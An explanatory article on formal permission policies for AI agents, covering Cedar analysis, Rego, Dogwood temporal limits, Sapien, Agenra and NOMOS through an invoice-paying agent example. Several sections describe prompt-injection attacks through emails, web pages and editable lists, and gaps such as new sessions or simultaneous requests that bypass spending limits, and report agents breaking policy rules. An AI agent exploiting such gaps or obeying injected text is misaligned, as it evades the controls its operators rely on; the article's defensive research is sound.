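The announcement uses the example of a photo-sharing application whose original policy lets people view photos they own, as well as any PNG or JPEG file that isn't private. A developer splits this policy into three to make it easier to read. The first lets owners view their photos, the second lets people view PNG and JPEG files, and the third forbids access to private photos. The tool reports that the new set is less permissive, because the third policy also stops owners from seeing their own private photos. When the developer moves the privacy condition into the second policy, the tool reports that the new version is equivalent to the original.

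An edit can also loosen a policy while seeming to tighten it. In another AWS example, an AI agent's policy permits bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 units, unless the product is a limited edition. Someone then adds a condition to the exception, so that it applies only to orders of more than 200 units. The extra condition makes the policy look stricter, but an order for 73 units of a limited edition now gets the discount.

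Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) introduces a similar check for CEL, a language that many programs use for short conditions. In its example, an AI agent rewrites a rule that allows ports 80 and 443 in production. The agent could easily write `is_prod && port == 80 || port == 443`, which would also allow port 443 outside production because `&&` takes precedence over `||`.

A single counterexample proves that two policies differ, but it may describe the difference poorly. For the edit to Rule 1, a solver could return either 501 or 3,127 euros, and the reader couldn't work out the new limit from either number. *PolicySummarizer*, a tool described in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025), uses the solver's solutions to characterize the whole difference.

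### How far to trust Cedar's analysis

A proof about a formula is useful only if the formula matches the policy. Cedar's developers have put most of their effort into making sure it does.

The Cedar symbolic compiler translates policies into SMT formulas. It turns Cedar's whole numbers into 64-bit numbers with the same limits and gives every expression a possible "error" result. The analysis can therefore account for a forbid policy that Cedar skips because of an error. Cedar's open-source compiler library can also check that a policy never produces an error. This check should catch the forbid policy that overflows when it multiplies an enormous payment by 100.

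Groups are harder to translate. In Cedar, a team can belong to another team, but membership can't be circular. Without this rule, a solver may return a counterexample in which team A is inside team B and team B is inside team A. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Cedar* that applying the rule to every possible team would make the problem undecidable, meaning that no method could always reach an answer. The compiler instead adds the rule only for the entities that the policies can look up. There are finitely many of these, so the problem stays decidable.

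The developers claim that the analysis is both sound and complete. Soundness means that any property it reports as proved holds in every case, and completeness means that any violation it reports is real. According to Torlak (2026), in *SymCert*, AWS's older analyser for its cloud permissions, Zelkova, is sound but not complete, so it can raise false alarms. It still handles a billion queries a day.

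In 2024, the proofs for Cedar's compiler existed on paper and a computer-checked version was under way. AWS announced the open-source tools on 16 June 2025, according to AWS News (2025). They include a compiler written and proved correct in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. Torlak has since described a fuller system that can also turn a solver's answer into a concrete request with its supporting data. The proofs caught subtle bugs in the compiler's translation, whereas VeriODD has only its 145 tests to support its own translation.

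Torlak verified five checks this way: whether policies deny everything, whether they allow everything, whether one set lies inside another, whether two sets are equivalent, and whether two sets have no request in common. For the check that policies deny everything, the theorems say roughly this:

- if the check succeeds, Cedar denies every well-formed request
- if the check returns a counterexample, the request is well-formed and Cedar allows it

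Both theorems assume that the solver is correct. They also assume that the input is "well-formed", meaning that the request comes with data on every entity that it or the policies mention, and that no group contains itself, directly or through other groups. Torlak says that almost any interesting property would fail without this assumption. The request must also fit the schema, so the company still has to check incoming requests.

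The proofs also don't directly cover the service that AWS runs. Its developers rewrote the analyses in Rust for production, and every day they test the Rust version against the Lean one on random inputs. This is strong evidence that the two agree, but it isn't a proof.

The analysis is fast on the examples published so far. In 2024, Cutler and colleagues checked one kind of rewrite in three sample applications. The median time to translate and solve was about 45 milliseconds for a model of Google Drive's permissions, 61 for one of GitHub's and 120 for a to-do list. In Torlak's newer tests of eight sample applications, the median times were under 20 milliseconds to generate a query and under 40 to solve it. The two sets of times aren't directly comparable, because each 2024 time covers several solver calls and the tests ran on different computers. Torlak's largest example took 7 seconds for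 448 queries, quick enough to run after every edit. But it had only 15 policies, so these results don't show how long the analysis would take for a company with hundreds of interacting policies.

The checks found possible mistakes in three of Torlak's eight applications. Cedar's developers had published all eight as examples for others to learn from.

### Why Rego is harder to analyse

OPA can check Rego rules against a schema, but Cutler and colleagues object that nobody has specified this check carefully or proved it sound. The check also covers only names and types, so it can't show whether an edit grants new permissions. If Rego has an equivalent of Cedar Analysis, it isn't well known.

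Cutler and colleagues think such a tool would be difficult to build because Rego descends from Datalog, and no program can decide in general whether two Datalog programs are equivalent. They develop a competing language, and their argument may be too strong. The Datalog result depends on recursion, in which a rule refers to itself. But their paper shows a Rego author using a library function to follow teams within teams, where Datalog authors would normally use recursion. Many real policies are also much simpler than the worst case.

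Some of Rego's other features are a more practical obstacle. A rule can fetch data from a server while OPA evaluates it, so a solver would have to allow for every possible reply. It might warn that the agent could pay a stranger, because the server could return an approved list that includes the stranger. Without a schema, the solver also has to consider amounts that are text, lists or null. A condition on every payment in a batch of any length can produce the same kind of general statement that Cedar's developers had to avoid for teams.

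Programs can also add their own functions to Rego, as Open Policy Agent's *package rego* documents. A solver could treat such a function as a black box that always gives the same output for the same input. That assumption can fail in Microsoft's *regorus*, another Rego interpreter, because it allows added functions that keep state between calls.

None of this affects the invoice policy from earlier, which uses only a tool name, a list of suppliers and an incident status. An engineer could translate it into a formula by hand in a few minutes. A company could probably get most of Cedar's analysis in Rego if it kept its payment rules this simple and wrote a schema, but it would give up much of the freedom that makes Rego attractive.

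### Correct proofs and wrong payments

Suppose the company proves that its policy never allows a payment based on ledger data more than 15 minutes old. The proof covers only the age stated in the request. If the accounting system reports 5 minutes when the data are four hours old, the proof is still correct and the supplier still gets paid twice. VeriODD's formula, which omits metres, has the same limitation, because a proof about the number 12 holds whatever unit the sensor uses. In Rule 2, the solver can treat the total of earlier payments as another number in the request, but it can't prove that somebody added them up correctly.

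The schema needs as much care as the values. Millstone and colleagues point out that Cedar's analysis of an agent's tool calls relies on a schema that accurately represents how software translates those calls into Cedar requests. Their released prototype has no such schema, and they didn't run the analysis on it.

A proof can also stop holding when the schema changes. Cutler and colleagues combine two policies, one for writing to a code repository and one for sorting its issues, into a single policy that lists both actions. The combined policy is equivalent to the separate ones until somebody adds a new action to the schema as a kind of writing. The combined policy then covers the new action and the separate ones don't, although nobody has edited a policy. The company should therefore repeat its proofs whenever an agent gets a new tool.

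*Formal Verification for Policy Configurations*, published by CNCF, the foundation that now hosts Cedar, distinguishes verification, which shows that a policy does what its author intended, from validation, which checks whether the intention was right. In its example, a policy correctly restricts access to some stored data, but its author then posts the access token in a public code repository. The solver reports the edit to Rule 1 as "more permissive" whether the finance director asked for the higher limit or somebody typed an extra zero. To catch the typo automatically, the company would need a separate statement of its intention, such as "never more than 1,000 euros", which a person would also have to write.

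Even with true values and sensible rules, a proof about an ODD does not show how well the system works inside it. A car may have an ODD that covers the whole city and still brake too late for a pedestrian. With fresh data, no open incident and a 480-euro invoice from an approved supplier, the invoice agent may still pay for goods that never arrived. Engineers can find such failures only by testing the system itself.

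## How can a limit depend on what the agent has already done?

Rule 2 of the invoice example limits total payments in any 24 hours to 2,000 euros. If the agent tries to pay five invoices of 490 euros in one afternoon, all to approved suppliers, each payment is within the 500-euro limit of Rule 1. A policy that checks only the current request would therefore allow all five, for a total of 2,450 euros.

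Millstone and colleagues mention that a series of acceptable actions can cross a cumulative limit, but they left rules with cumulative limits out of their evaluation. Enforcing Rule 2 requires a component that records what the agent has already paid. This can be ordinary software outside the policy language or the policy engine itself.

### A running total as an attribute

The simplest remedy keeps the policy stateless. The company's payment software adds up the agent's payments from the last 24 hours and sends the total with each request, as it does with the ledger's age. In Cedar, with amounts in cents, the rule could be:

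```
forbid (
    principal,
    action == Action::"payInvoice",
    resource
)
when { context.amountCents > 200000 - context.spentCents };
```

After four payments of 490 euros, the total is 1,960 euros, which leaves 40 euros before the limit. The fifth payment is larger than that, so Cedar denies it. As with the incident status, a schema should make both attributes required. The policy subtracts the total from the limit, instead of adding the payment to the total, so that a very large payment can't cause an overflow.

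The payment software needs the time and amount of every payment, not just a running total, because each payment stops counting toward the limit after 24 hours. A counter that resets at midnight would be easier to build, but it would let the agent pay 2,000 euros at 23:50 and another 2,000 at 00:10.

### Two payments at once

Agents can send several tool calls in parallel. Suppose an agent has spent 1,700 euros and requests two payments of 300 euros at the same time. If the software reads the total for both requests before it records either payment, each check calculates a new total of 2,000 euros, which is within the limit. Both payments then go out, and the agent has spent 2,300 euros.

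The usual fix is to reserve the amount before approving the payment. The software checks the total and adds the new amount in a single step that no other request can interrupt. One request raises the total from 1,700 to 2,000 and goes ahead. The other would raise it to 2,300, so the software refuses it. The Cedar policy then has to change too. If the total already includes the current payment, the policy should compare the total alone with 2,000 euros, or it will count the payment twice.

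Reserving money also means deciding what to do when a payment fails. If the bank rejects the payment, the software can safely release the reservation. If the connection drops before the bank responds, the payment may have gone through, so it's safer to keep the reservation until somebody has checked.

### Rule 2 in Dogwood

Dogwood moves the tracking of an agent's past actions into the policy engine. AWS released it in August 2026 as an open-source language for governing what agents do. Every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy, and Dogwood adds a `when temporal` block whose conditions can refer to earlier events. According to InfoQ, these conditions are based on metric first-order temporal logic, a formal logic for statements about which events happened, with what data, and how long ago.

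AgentCore records a request event when it authorizes a call, a response event when the tool succeeds, and an error event when a policy denies the call or the tool fails. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* includes a rule that caps the sum of an agent's transfers. Adapted to Rule 2, with shortened names, it becomes:

```
forbid (
    principal,
    action == Action::"payInvoice",
    resource
)
when temporal {
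    exists (spent: Long).
        (sum cents for (cents: Long), (t: Timepoint).
            where (formerly within 24h
                (Action::"payInvoice"::request{
                    eventResource: resource,
                    input.amountCents: cents
                } && tp(t)))) == spent
        && spent > 200000
};
```

The inner part finds every payment request from the last 24 hours and takes its amount. The time `t` is presumably there so that two payments of 490 euros count as two. The policy adds up the amounts, including the current request, and forbids the payment if the total is over 2,000 euros. (AWS's sample uses `>=`, which would also refuse a payment that brings the total to exactly 2,000.)

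The line `eventResource: resource` restricts the sum to events with the same resource as the current request, and AWS requires this line in every temporal condition. In AgentCore the resource is the gateway, so the sum covers all suppliers. If the supplier were the resource, as in the earlier Cedar example, the agent could spend 2,000 euros with each supplier.

Simultaneous requests can still exceed a limit in Dogwood, but the fix is a one-word change to the policy, which a reviewer could easily miss. InfoQ retells AWS's example of three $2,000 transfers that arrive together under a $5,000 cap. A policy that sums responses allows all three because none has finished, while a policy that sums requests denies the third.

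AWS's sample for one-time approvals seems to have this weakness. It permits a transfer if an approval came within the last hour and no transfer has completed since then. Two transfers sent at the same time after a single approval would both meet that condition.

Some rules about order are easy to write in Dogwood. For example, the company could permit a payment only if the agent successfully downloaded the ledger within the last 15 minutes. That would have prevented the double payment in the original example, because the connection had been down since six. This rule isn't quite the same as Rule 4, though, since a successful download can still contain old data.

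### When the history starts again

AgentCore keeps a separate history for each session, and the caller supplies the session's ID. AWS warns that a limit based on this history is "not a security control against a determined caller", who can start a new session. For the invoice agent, Rule 2 would become a limit of 2,000 euros per session. The company could have its own software choose the ID, prevent the model from changing it, and reuse the same ID.

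The total can still be lost when somebody adds or updates a temporal policy. AWS then ends the active sessions, because their histories no longer match the rules, and the next session starts with an empty history. If a colleague edits an unrelated temporal policy at noon, an agent that spent 2,000 euros in the morning could spend another 2,000 in the afternoon.

A temporal condition can cover at most the past 24 hours, which is just enough for Rule 2 but too short for a monthly budget. AWS also allows only 25 temporal policies per engine and three temporal operators per policy.

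### Permitted sequences in Sapien

The company knows in advance what its invoice agent is for, but nobody knows what a user will ask a general-purpose assistant to do next. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore has a language model write a new policy for each task. Each policy describes the permitted sequences of tool calls with a regular expression, a pattern that programmers normally use to search text. In this notation, a dot means "then", a plus sign between two calls means "or", a star means "any number of times", and `||` lets two subtasks interleave.

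Here is an illustrative policy for the request "Pay Brandt's invoice":

```
list_invoices@inv . pay_invoice(supplier="Brandt",
                                amount=PREDICATE(on_list))

def on_list(amount):
    return any(i["supplier"] == "Brandt" and i["amount"] == amount
               for i in inv.result)
```

The agent has to list the invoices before it can pay anything. `@inv` stores the result of that call under the name `inv`. The payment must go to Brandt, and the Python function checks that the amount matches one of Brandt's invoices on the list. The pattern ends after one payment, so Sapien denies a second one.

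Sometimes a call could belong to more than one step. In one of the paper's examples, the agent has to forward an invoice from Acme and answer a question from Bob, and both subtasks begin with a search of the inbox. After two searches, Sapien records both ways to match the searches to the subtasks. When the agent forwards an email, only one of the matches satisfies the condition that the email is Acme's invoice, and Sapien drops the other.

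The language has two features for tasks that a fixed pattern can't capture:

- `defer` leaves a hole in the policy. For "Do the tasks on my TODO list", the policy at first permits only a visit to the page with the list. A model then writes the rest of the policy from what the page contains. An attacker who can edit the list can therefore influence the policy.
- `verify_with_ai` puts a narrow yes-or-no question to a language model, such as whether an email faithfully summarizes a document. An attacker may trick that model, but a wrong "yes" can't override the other conditions.

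Tiffany and colleagues argue that an attacker can't use a web page or an email to influence the model that writes the initial policy, because that model reads only the user's request and the tools' documentation. They don't formally prove that the policy matches what the user wants.

The security test assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent, and checked whether the policy permitted *any* sequence of calls that achieved the attacker's goal. It counted every `verify_with_ai` check as passed and treated a hole filled from an attacker's text as permitting everything. The baseline was a list of allowed tools, also written by a model for each task. The tasks came from the benchmarks AgentDojo, where most tasks take a few steps, and Toolathlon, where they take dozens.

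| Test | Attacks blocked by tool list | Attacks blocked by Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 949 attacks, four models | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, 212 attacks, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Toolathlon, 40 attacks, four models | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |

Agents completed only slightly less work with Sapien. They finished one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than with no policy, and 43 instead of 45 of 80 runs on the smaller Toolathlon set. More than 80% of the attacks that succeeded on either benchmark depended on the meaning of some text, which ordinary code can't judge.

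These numbers don't show how much of the benefit comes from memory. The tool list has no conditions on arguments, so Sapien would probably have beaten it even without any record of earlier calls. A stateless policy that also checked suppliers and amounts would have been a better comparison.

Sapien isn't well suited to Rule 2 either. Each policy covers one task, so ten tasks in a day have ten separate histories. Sapien also doesn't update the history until the tool returns a result, so two simultaneous payments could both pass a limit on the total unless the surrounding software runs calls one at a time.

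### Permissions that run out in Agenra

Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, treat a permission as something an agent can use up. Their main example is an agent that has to send the public parts of a private report to Alice, once. These are the central lines of the policy, shortened:

```
origin report_body { via: Send argument: body producer: Sanitize }

contract deliver_report {
  resolve target: Lookup() -> destination
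  user: [ message.send(@target) { args: [recipient, body] } ]
  application: same
}
```

The `origin` line requires the message body to be the output of `Sanitize`, a tool that selects the public fields, so identical text from another source doesn't qualify. The `resolve` line takes Alice's address from a particular directory lookup, so an address in a malicious email can't replace it. The `user` line permits one message to that address, because a permission has a quota of one unless the author writes another number. Every action also needs a permission from the application's own list, which here contains the same permission.

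Agenra counts each call against the quota before the tool runs and handles one call at a time, which solves the problem of simultaneous requests. It never restores the quota after a failed call, so if the mail server crashes, the agent has used its one attempt, whether or not Alice got the report.

Agenra can't express Rule 2 exactly because its quotas count actions, not euros. The nearest equivalent is a quota of four payments of at most 500 euros each. This keeps the total within 2,000 euros, but it would also block a fifth payment of 20 euros. The quota has no timed reset, so it would apply per task, not per day.

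Memory also complicates edits. Shivakumar and colleagues describe an agent with one permission to delete B and, below it, one to delete A. Somebody widens the first permission so that it covers either object. Agenra uses the first permission that fits and still has quota left, with these results:

| Attempted sequence | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Delete A, then B | both allowed | deletion of B refused |
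| Delete A, then A again | second deletion refused | both allowed |

An edit to a policy can break a legitimate sequence of requests and allow a forbidden one, even if every individual request the old policy could allow is still possible under the new one. A containment check on individual requests would find nothing lost. Choosing more cleverly which permission to use can't always help. If one single-use permission covers A or B and another covers A or C, the engine has to use one of them for A before it knows whether B or C comes next.

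Shivakumar and colleagues use Lean to check whether an edit preserves every sequence of calls that worked before. They also prove that each quota holds and that an argument came from the tool the policy names. The proofs cover the core that checks each call, but they assume calls run one at a time and that the Python code around the core translates everything correctly.

In a test on 51 edits that the researchers wrote, Agenra certified all 21 that preserved the old sequences and none of the 30 that didn't. It also certified a real change in Dyad, an open-source app builder, that raised a quota of free messages from five to ten. The match with Dyad is only partial, because Dyad refunds failed messages and its quota expires after a set period. A certified edit can still be unsafe. Raising the report agent's quota to two preserves every old sequence but also lets the agent send the report twice.

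The trials with live agents are less persuasive. In one set of fixed attacks, the Qwen model sent the raw report in 15 of 20 runs without protection and in none with Agenra. But a simple handwritten guard did equally well, and Qwen completed only 5 of the 20 tasks under any of the three arrangements. These trials used an earlier policy without the `origin` rule. When the researchers replayed the recorded calls, that policy let through five messages with the wrong kind of body, all of which the new rule rejects.

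### An ODD and a scenario

Automated-driving engineers describe conditions separately from sequences of events. An ODD describes the conditions at a given moment, such as a dry motorway in daylight. A scenario describes a sequence of events, such as a lorry pulling in front of the car and braking, so that the car has to react. The car may be inside its ODD throughout. Engineers use scenarios to test the car, not to define where it may drive, so an ODD has no real equivalent of a rule like "list the invoices before paying one".

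The separation isn't complete, because a monitor has to time the rain to check a boundary such as ISO's two minutes of heavy rain. But "heavy rain for the last 90 seconds" is still a current value, and so is "1,700 euros spent in the last 24 hours". If the total is an attribute, an ODD-style definition can express Rule 2 without new features, although some component outside the definition still has to calculate the total.

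Scenarios were originally used as tests, and they would be useful as tests for agents too. They could cover three cases that a test of single requests would miss: five payments of 490 euros, two simultaneous payments of 300 euros, and a new session at noon.

### What memory costs

Looking up the history is usually quick. Sapien's ordinary checks take less than a millisecond. In Agenra, a whole workflow of three to five calls takes between 1.3 and 3 milliseconds, tools included. Dogwood may slow down as its log of events grows. Writing the policy in Sapien takes much longer, an average of 148 seconds per task on Toolathlon with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The average task took 679 seconds in all, compared with 548 without a policy.

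Limits that depend on past actions complicate analysis more. Cedar's solver tools can still check a policy that receives the total as an attribute, but they can't check Dogwood's temporal conditions. When Agenra can't certify an edit, it can search through possible sequences of calls, but the number of sequences grows very fast as more events are allowed. For the report agent, a search of up to six events visited about 67,000 states in 0.8 seconds, while a search of up to eight visited 12.3 million in 154 seconds.

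The history also has to be accurate. According to InfoQ's summary, AWS's requirements for running Dogwood include trusted timestamps, authenticated events, durable storage and strict separation between customers. The company needs much the same things for a reliable counter of its own.

For Rule 2, I expect the company would do best with a counter in its payment software that reserves each amount before approval. The counter can cover every session and survives policy edits, and the Cedar policy can still be analyzed. Dogwood is more attractive for rules about order, such as requiring an approval before a payment.

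A log of the agent's calls contains only what the agent did. In the original example, the office had already paid the invoice by hand, so the agent's history would not have shown the payment. To prevent a second payment, a rule against paying an invoice twice has to check an up-to-date ledger.

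## What tools exist to write, test and enforce the rules?

ODD tools mainly produce evidence about how well a system performs, while policy tools mainly allow or refuse live requests. For example, an engineer loads an ODD into a simulator to test whether the car can handle the conditions in it. When a security team loads a policy into a gateway, the gateway immediately starts refusing payments that violate it. ASAM lists development, simulation, safety analysis and regulatory paperwork as uses for OpenODD. It doesn't list live control, though a monitor in the car could use the same file.

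| Step | ODD | Permission policy |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | YAML, a spreadsheet, OpenSCENARIO DSL or Pkl | Cedar, Rego or a translation from English |
| Validating | check values against ranges and a taxonomy | check names and types against a schema, look for rules that can't apply |
| Testing | run the car through scenarios and measure coverage | send sample requests and compare the decisions |
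| Distributing | send the file to suppliers, test centres and regulators | load the rules into every decision point |
| Enforcing | a monitor compares the COD with the ODD | an enforcement point passes or blocks each request |
| Logging | conditions and how the car behaved in them | requests and decisions |

### Converting an ODD

A program that converts an OpenODD file from YAML to a spreadsheet has to preserve the logic as well as the values. The parking assistant's ODD excludes spaces that are both snowy and on the shoulder. A spreadsheet with one row per condition doesn't show that both conditions must hold unless another column records it. If the receiving software joins the rows with "or" instead, the ODD excludes every snowy space. Spreadsheet programs can also change the values, for example by turning the range 3-5 into a date. A sensible test is to convert the file to the other format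 and back, then evaluate both versions on the same few hundred situations.

Pkl can export its files to other formats but can't convert them back. The formats include YAML, JSON, XML and several others, according to Skoglund and colleagues. A build system can use Pkl's checks to stop a release when somebody enters an impossible lane width.

The exported file doesn't contain the checks, though. It might give a speed limit of 15 but not the rule that the limit must lie between 0 and 30. An engineer who edits the export could enter 300 without an error, so the team should change the Pkl source and export it again. YAML from Pkl isn't automatically OpenODD, because its names and structure come from the Pkl template. Skoglund and colleagues add that Pkl has no version management, so the team needs another tool to record who approved each change.

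### Which tools support OpenODD 1.0.0?

ASAM credits 21 organizations with writing the standard, including AVL, dSPACE and Foretellix, which sell software for testing vehicles. Helping to write a standard doesn't show that a company's products can read it, and there seems to be little public evidence of working support.

| Tool | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenODD DSL editor | follows the ASAM standard | documented functions for taxonomies, quantities and units |
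| VeriODD | reads YAML close to OpenODD's | a working translator with 145 tests, full alignment still to come |
| Pkl templates | export ODDs as YAML or JSON | working exports, compatibility with OpenODD not yet assessed |

ASAM also offers the Quality Checker, an open-source framework that tests whether files comply with its standards. It works with any ASAM standard, but the checks come in separate libraries, so testing OpenODD files requires a library written for them.

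In a more convincing demonstration, one vendor would export an ODD from its editor and another would load it into a simulator. Both would have to classify the same situations identically. A company that wants OpenODD so that it can change suppliers later could reasonably ask for this before buying.

### How much of the domain have the tests covered?

Test engineers keep libraries of scenarios, and an ODD helps them choose which to run. If a feature works only on dry motorways, a scenario in which a lorry brakes suddenly on a dry motorway tests normal driving, while the same scenario in rain tests whether the car detects that it has left its domain. ASAM argues that choosing scenarios will be easier if engineers can write them in the same language as ODDs, OpenSCENARIO DSL.

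Coverage is the share of the domain that the tests have exercised, and it depends on whether you count single values, pairs or full combinations. Suppose an ODD allows three levels each of rain, light and traffic, which makes 27 combinations. Three tests can include all nine levels, for 100% coverage of single values, but cover only 3 of the 27 combinations (11%). Nine well-chosen tests can include every pair of levels from different attributes. With 20 attributes of three levels each, there are about 3.5 billion combinations, so testing them all is impractical.

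Coverage also differs from exposure, which is how often a condition occurs in real driving. If 80% of a car's driving is in dry weather, daylight and light traffic, tests of that one combination account for most of its driving but only 4% of the combinations. Coverage counts tests whether or not the car passed them.

Before version 1.0.0, ASAM expected OpenODD to support statistics on exposure, on the system's performance and on how its ODD grows or shrinks over time. ASAM also wrote then that exactly how ODDs would fit into tests was still undecided. The invoice agent could use the same statistics. If its ledger is fresh 99% of the time, a month of ordinary work will provide very little evidence of how the agent behaves with stale data.

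### Testing a policy

For a policy, a test is a made-up request with an expected decision. OPA runs every rule whose name begins with `test_`, and the keyword `with` replaces the real input. This test checks that the invoice agent can't pay when the incident status is missing:

```
test_missing_status if {
    not allow with input as {"tool": "pay_invoice", "supplier": "Brandt"}
        with data.approved_suppliers as ["Brandt"]
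}
```

The original Rego policy, which treats a missing status as no incident, fails this test, and the repaired one passes.

OPA can report coverage too, but it counts lines of code. Two tests of payments to Brandt, one with an open incident and one without, would run every line of the original policy, so OPA would report 100% coverage even though the tests would miss the fault.

Cedar's validator compares policies with the schema, so it doesn't need sample requests. AgentCore always runs this check when somebody adds a policy. AWS's *Policy create and update* describes a second check, which examines the new policy together with all existing ones to find policies that are too permissive, too restrictive or ineffective. A company using AgentCore can make it reject a policy with any such finding, or switch the second check off.

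"Too permissive" has a narrow meaning here. AWS gives the example of a policy that allows every request for an action. If somebody raised the invoice agent's limit from 500 euros to 5 million, the policy would still refuse a payment of 6 million, so this check probably wouldn't flag the change.

Banning all actions is a legitimate way to stop an agent in an emergency, but under the strict setting AgentCore would presumably reject the ban as too restrictive. The company should test such a ban before an emergency. It should also check that a new ban has taken effect, because AgentCore first reports that it is creating the policy and only later whether it succeeded. In one of AWS's examples, creation fails because the policy names a tool that doesn't exist.

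### Bundles and decision logs

A company may run dozens of copies of OPA. Each can regularly download a bundle, a compressed archive of policies and data, from a central server. The company can sign its bundles so that OPA rejects any that an attacker has altered. If a new bundle is faulty, OPA continues with the old one. This keeps payments running, but a ban the company has published may not be in force.

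OPA can send a record of each decision to a log server. The record includes the input, the result, the time and the version of the bundle, so an auditor can see which rules allowed a payment. The input may contain bank details, which OPA can remove from the log.

Logs also supply test cases. Before changing Rule 1, the company can evaluate last month's requests under the new policy and list every decision that differs. Automated-driving engineers can similarly use recorded drives to find out how much of the driving a revised ODD would include.

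### Writing rules in English

Most companies already have their rules in English, in a finance manual or an agent's prompt, and AgentCore can translate them into Cedar. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* advises policy writers to specify who may act, what they may do and under what conditions. A sentence that lets the user "refund-agent" process refunds below $500 becomes a permit policy with one condition on the username and another on the amount. A sentence that allows transfers of a "reasonable" amount doesn't give the translator a figure to compare the amount with.

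A language model writes the policy, and Cedar checks it against a schema made from the tool descriptions. Cedar Analysis then looks for faults such as impossible conditions, and the findings guide corrections. AWS says this significantly improves accuracy but gives no figures.

One of AWS's own examples of a mistake shows the limits of these checks. The faulty sentence lets certain administrators update insurance coverage. AWS's corrected version adds that the insurance policy must be active and the coverage must be for liability or collision. The shorter sentence would translate without error, and no program could work out the missing conditions from it.

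AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a newer translator for rules about earlier actions. It splits a document into single rules and sets aside those that Dogwood can't express. These include a duty to act in the customer's best interest, which isn't a condition on any particular action, and a ban on weekend transfers, which would need a day-of-the-week function that Dogwood lacks. It translates the rest and checks them with Dogwood's compiler. If a policy fails, the model tries again with the error messages, up to a fixed number of times.

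One successfully translated rule forbids transfers unless the caller has verified their identity for the same account in the last 15 minutes. The translator turns this into a *permit* policy with verification as a condition, which blocks unverified transfers only as long as no other policy permits them. If a colleague later permits all transfers below $100, unverified callers can make them, because one permit is enough. A *forbid* policy with verification as the exception would have preserved the original rule.

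The other source sentence is a rule that blocks a transfer if it would bring the total for the past 12 hours above $50,000. The policy adds up only the transfers in the current session, although the sentence has no such restriction. Rule 2 would have the same gap in Dogwood. AWS lists limits across sessions among the rules it can't enforce.

### From a hospital policy to Cedar

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, measured a similar translator on agents that work with patient records. They work for Sondera, which publishes the software that enforces the resulting policies. Their method has four steps:

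1. Software generates a Cedar schema from the descriptions of the agent's tools.
2. A language model writes policies from the schema, the agent's prompt, the tool descriptions and the policy documents.
3. Cedar's own tools check the syntax and look for contradictions and policies that have no effect.
4. Another language model judges whether the policies match the source text.

Problems found in the last two steps go back to the first model for another attempt.

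Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs from the MedAgentBench benchmark through their Cedar policies and counted how many Cedar would have blocked. MedAgentBench has no safety policy, but an earlier project by Hong and colleagues had written one with 88 rules and enforced 23 of them in handwritten code, which served as the baseline.

| Recorded runs | Broke one of the 23 handwritten rules | Blocked by Cedar |
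|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks, plain web requests | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| Ordinary tasks, specific tools | 23.0% | 57.7% |
| Ordinary tasks, tools and handwritten rules | 0.0% | 55.7% |
| Adversarial tasks, plain web requests | 78.0% | 72.0% |
| Adversarial tasks, specific tools | 62.0% | 82.0% |
| Adversarial tasks, tools and handwritten rules | 0.0% | 85.7% |

Cedar's block rate is lower with plain web requests, although Mondl and colleagues write that it is consistently higher because the translation covers more of the policy. The translation does cover more, but a high block rate doesn't show that the blocks were right. In the ordinary runs with handwritten rules, the agent tried to change a record 86 times, and Cedar blocked 85 of those runs, while a policy banning all changes would have blocked all 86.

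The two rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and get the user's confirmation before a change. Probably few of the recorded conversations included that step. Mondl and colleagues didn't measure whether an agent could still do its job under these policies.

The Cedar rules weren't all translated automatically from the policy text either. To make the comparison fair, another model transcribed some of them from Hong and colleagues' server code. Four of the policy's eight sections have no Cedar rules because they cover things like the agent's manner and clinical reasoning, which Cedar rules can't check from a tool call.

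The published policies also have gaps, although they are valid Cedar. One file permits everything by default, so safety depends entirely on the bans. The ban on unconfirmed changes applies only if the request includes a session record that marks the change as unconfirmed. The schema makes this record optional, and without it the change goes through. Mondl and colleagues' software blocks actions when the policy engine has an error, but a missing record causes no error because the policy checks that the record exists before reading it.

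Another rule is supposed to stop searches that don't identify a patient. It checks the request for the exact text `"patient_id":null`. A request that omits the field doesn't match, so the search is allowed unless other software fills in the null.

### NOMOS and the rules that block themselves

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) gives the language model much less freedom. A person first lists the conditions that rules may use, such as "the ticket is basic economy", and records which tool arguments each condition reads and which tools can satisfy it.

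NOMOS then splits the written policy into clauses. A small model, Gemma 4 26B, matches the clauses to conditions and tools five times. Ordinary code checks each resulting rule and repairs or rejects faulty ones, and NOMOS then keeps the rules that win a majority vote. NOMOS stores each rule with its source sentence, and a gate checks the agent's tool calls against the stored rules without using a language model.

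The code checks for faults that are easy to overlook. A shop's policy required the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could have got past that point. A solver that checks requests one at a time might not detect this, because the rule does allow requests from authenticated customers.

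Among the model's candidate rules, 29 of 79 for an airline and 7 of 53 for a shop had a structural fault. After NOMOS merged duplicates, 10 airline rules and 5 shop rules remained. In a separate experiment with all checks switched off, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 shop rules couldn't work.

Yu and colleagues tested the rules on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. The baseline was the same agent with the written policy in its prompt and no gate.

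| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Shop, no gate | Shop, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes that broke a rule | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Changes carried out | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |

A separate handwritten set of rules determined what counted as a violation. Neither difference in completed tasks is statistically significant, but the gate significantly improved the airline agent's consistency over two to four attempts at the same task. When the gate used the handwritten airline rules instead, the agent completed 42.8% of tasks, so the compiled rules did at least as well by that measure.

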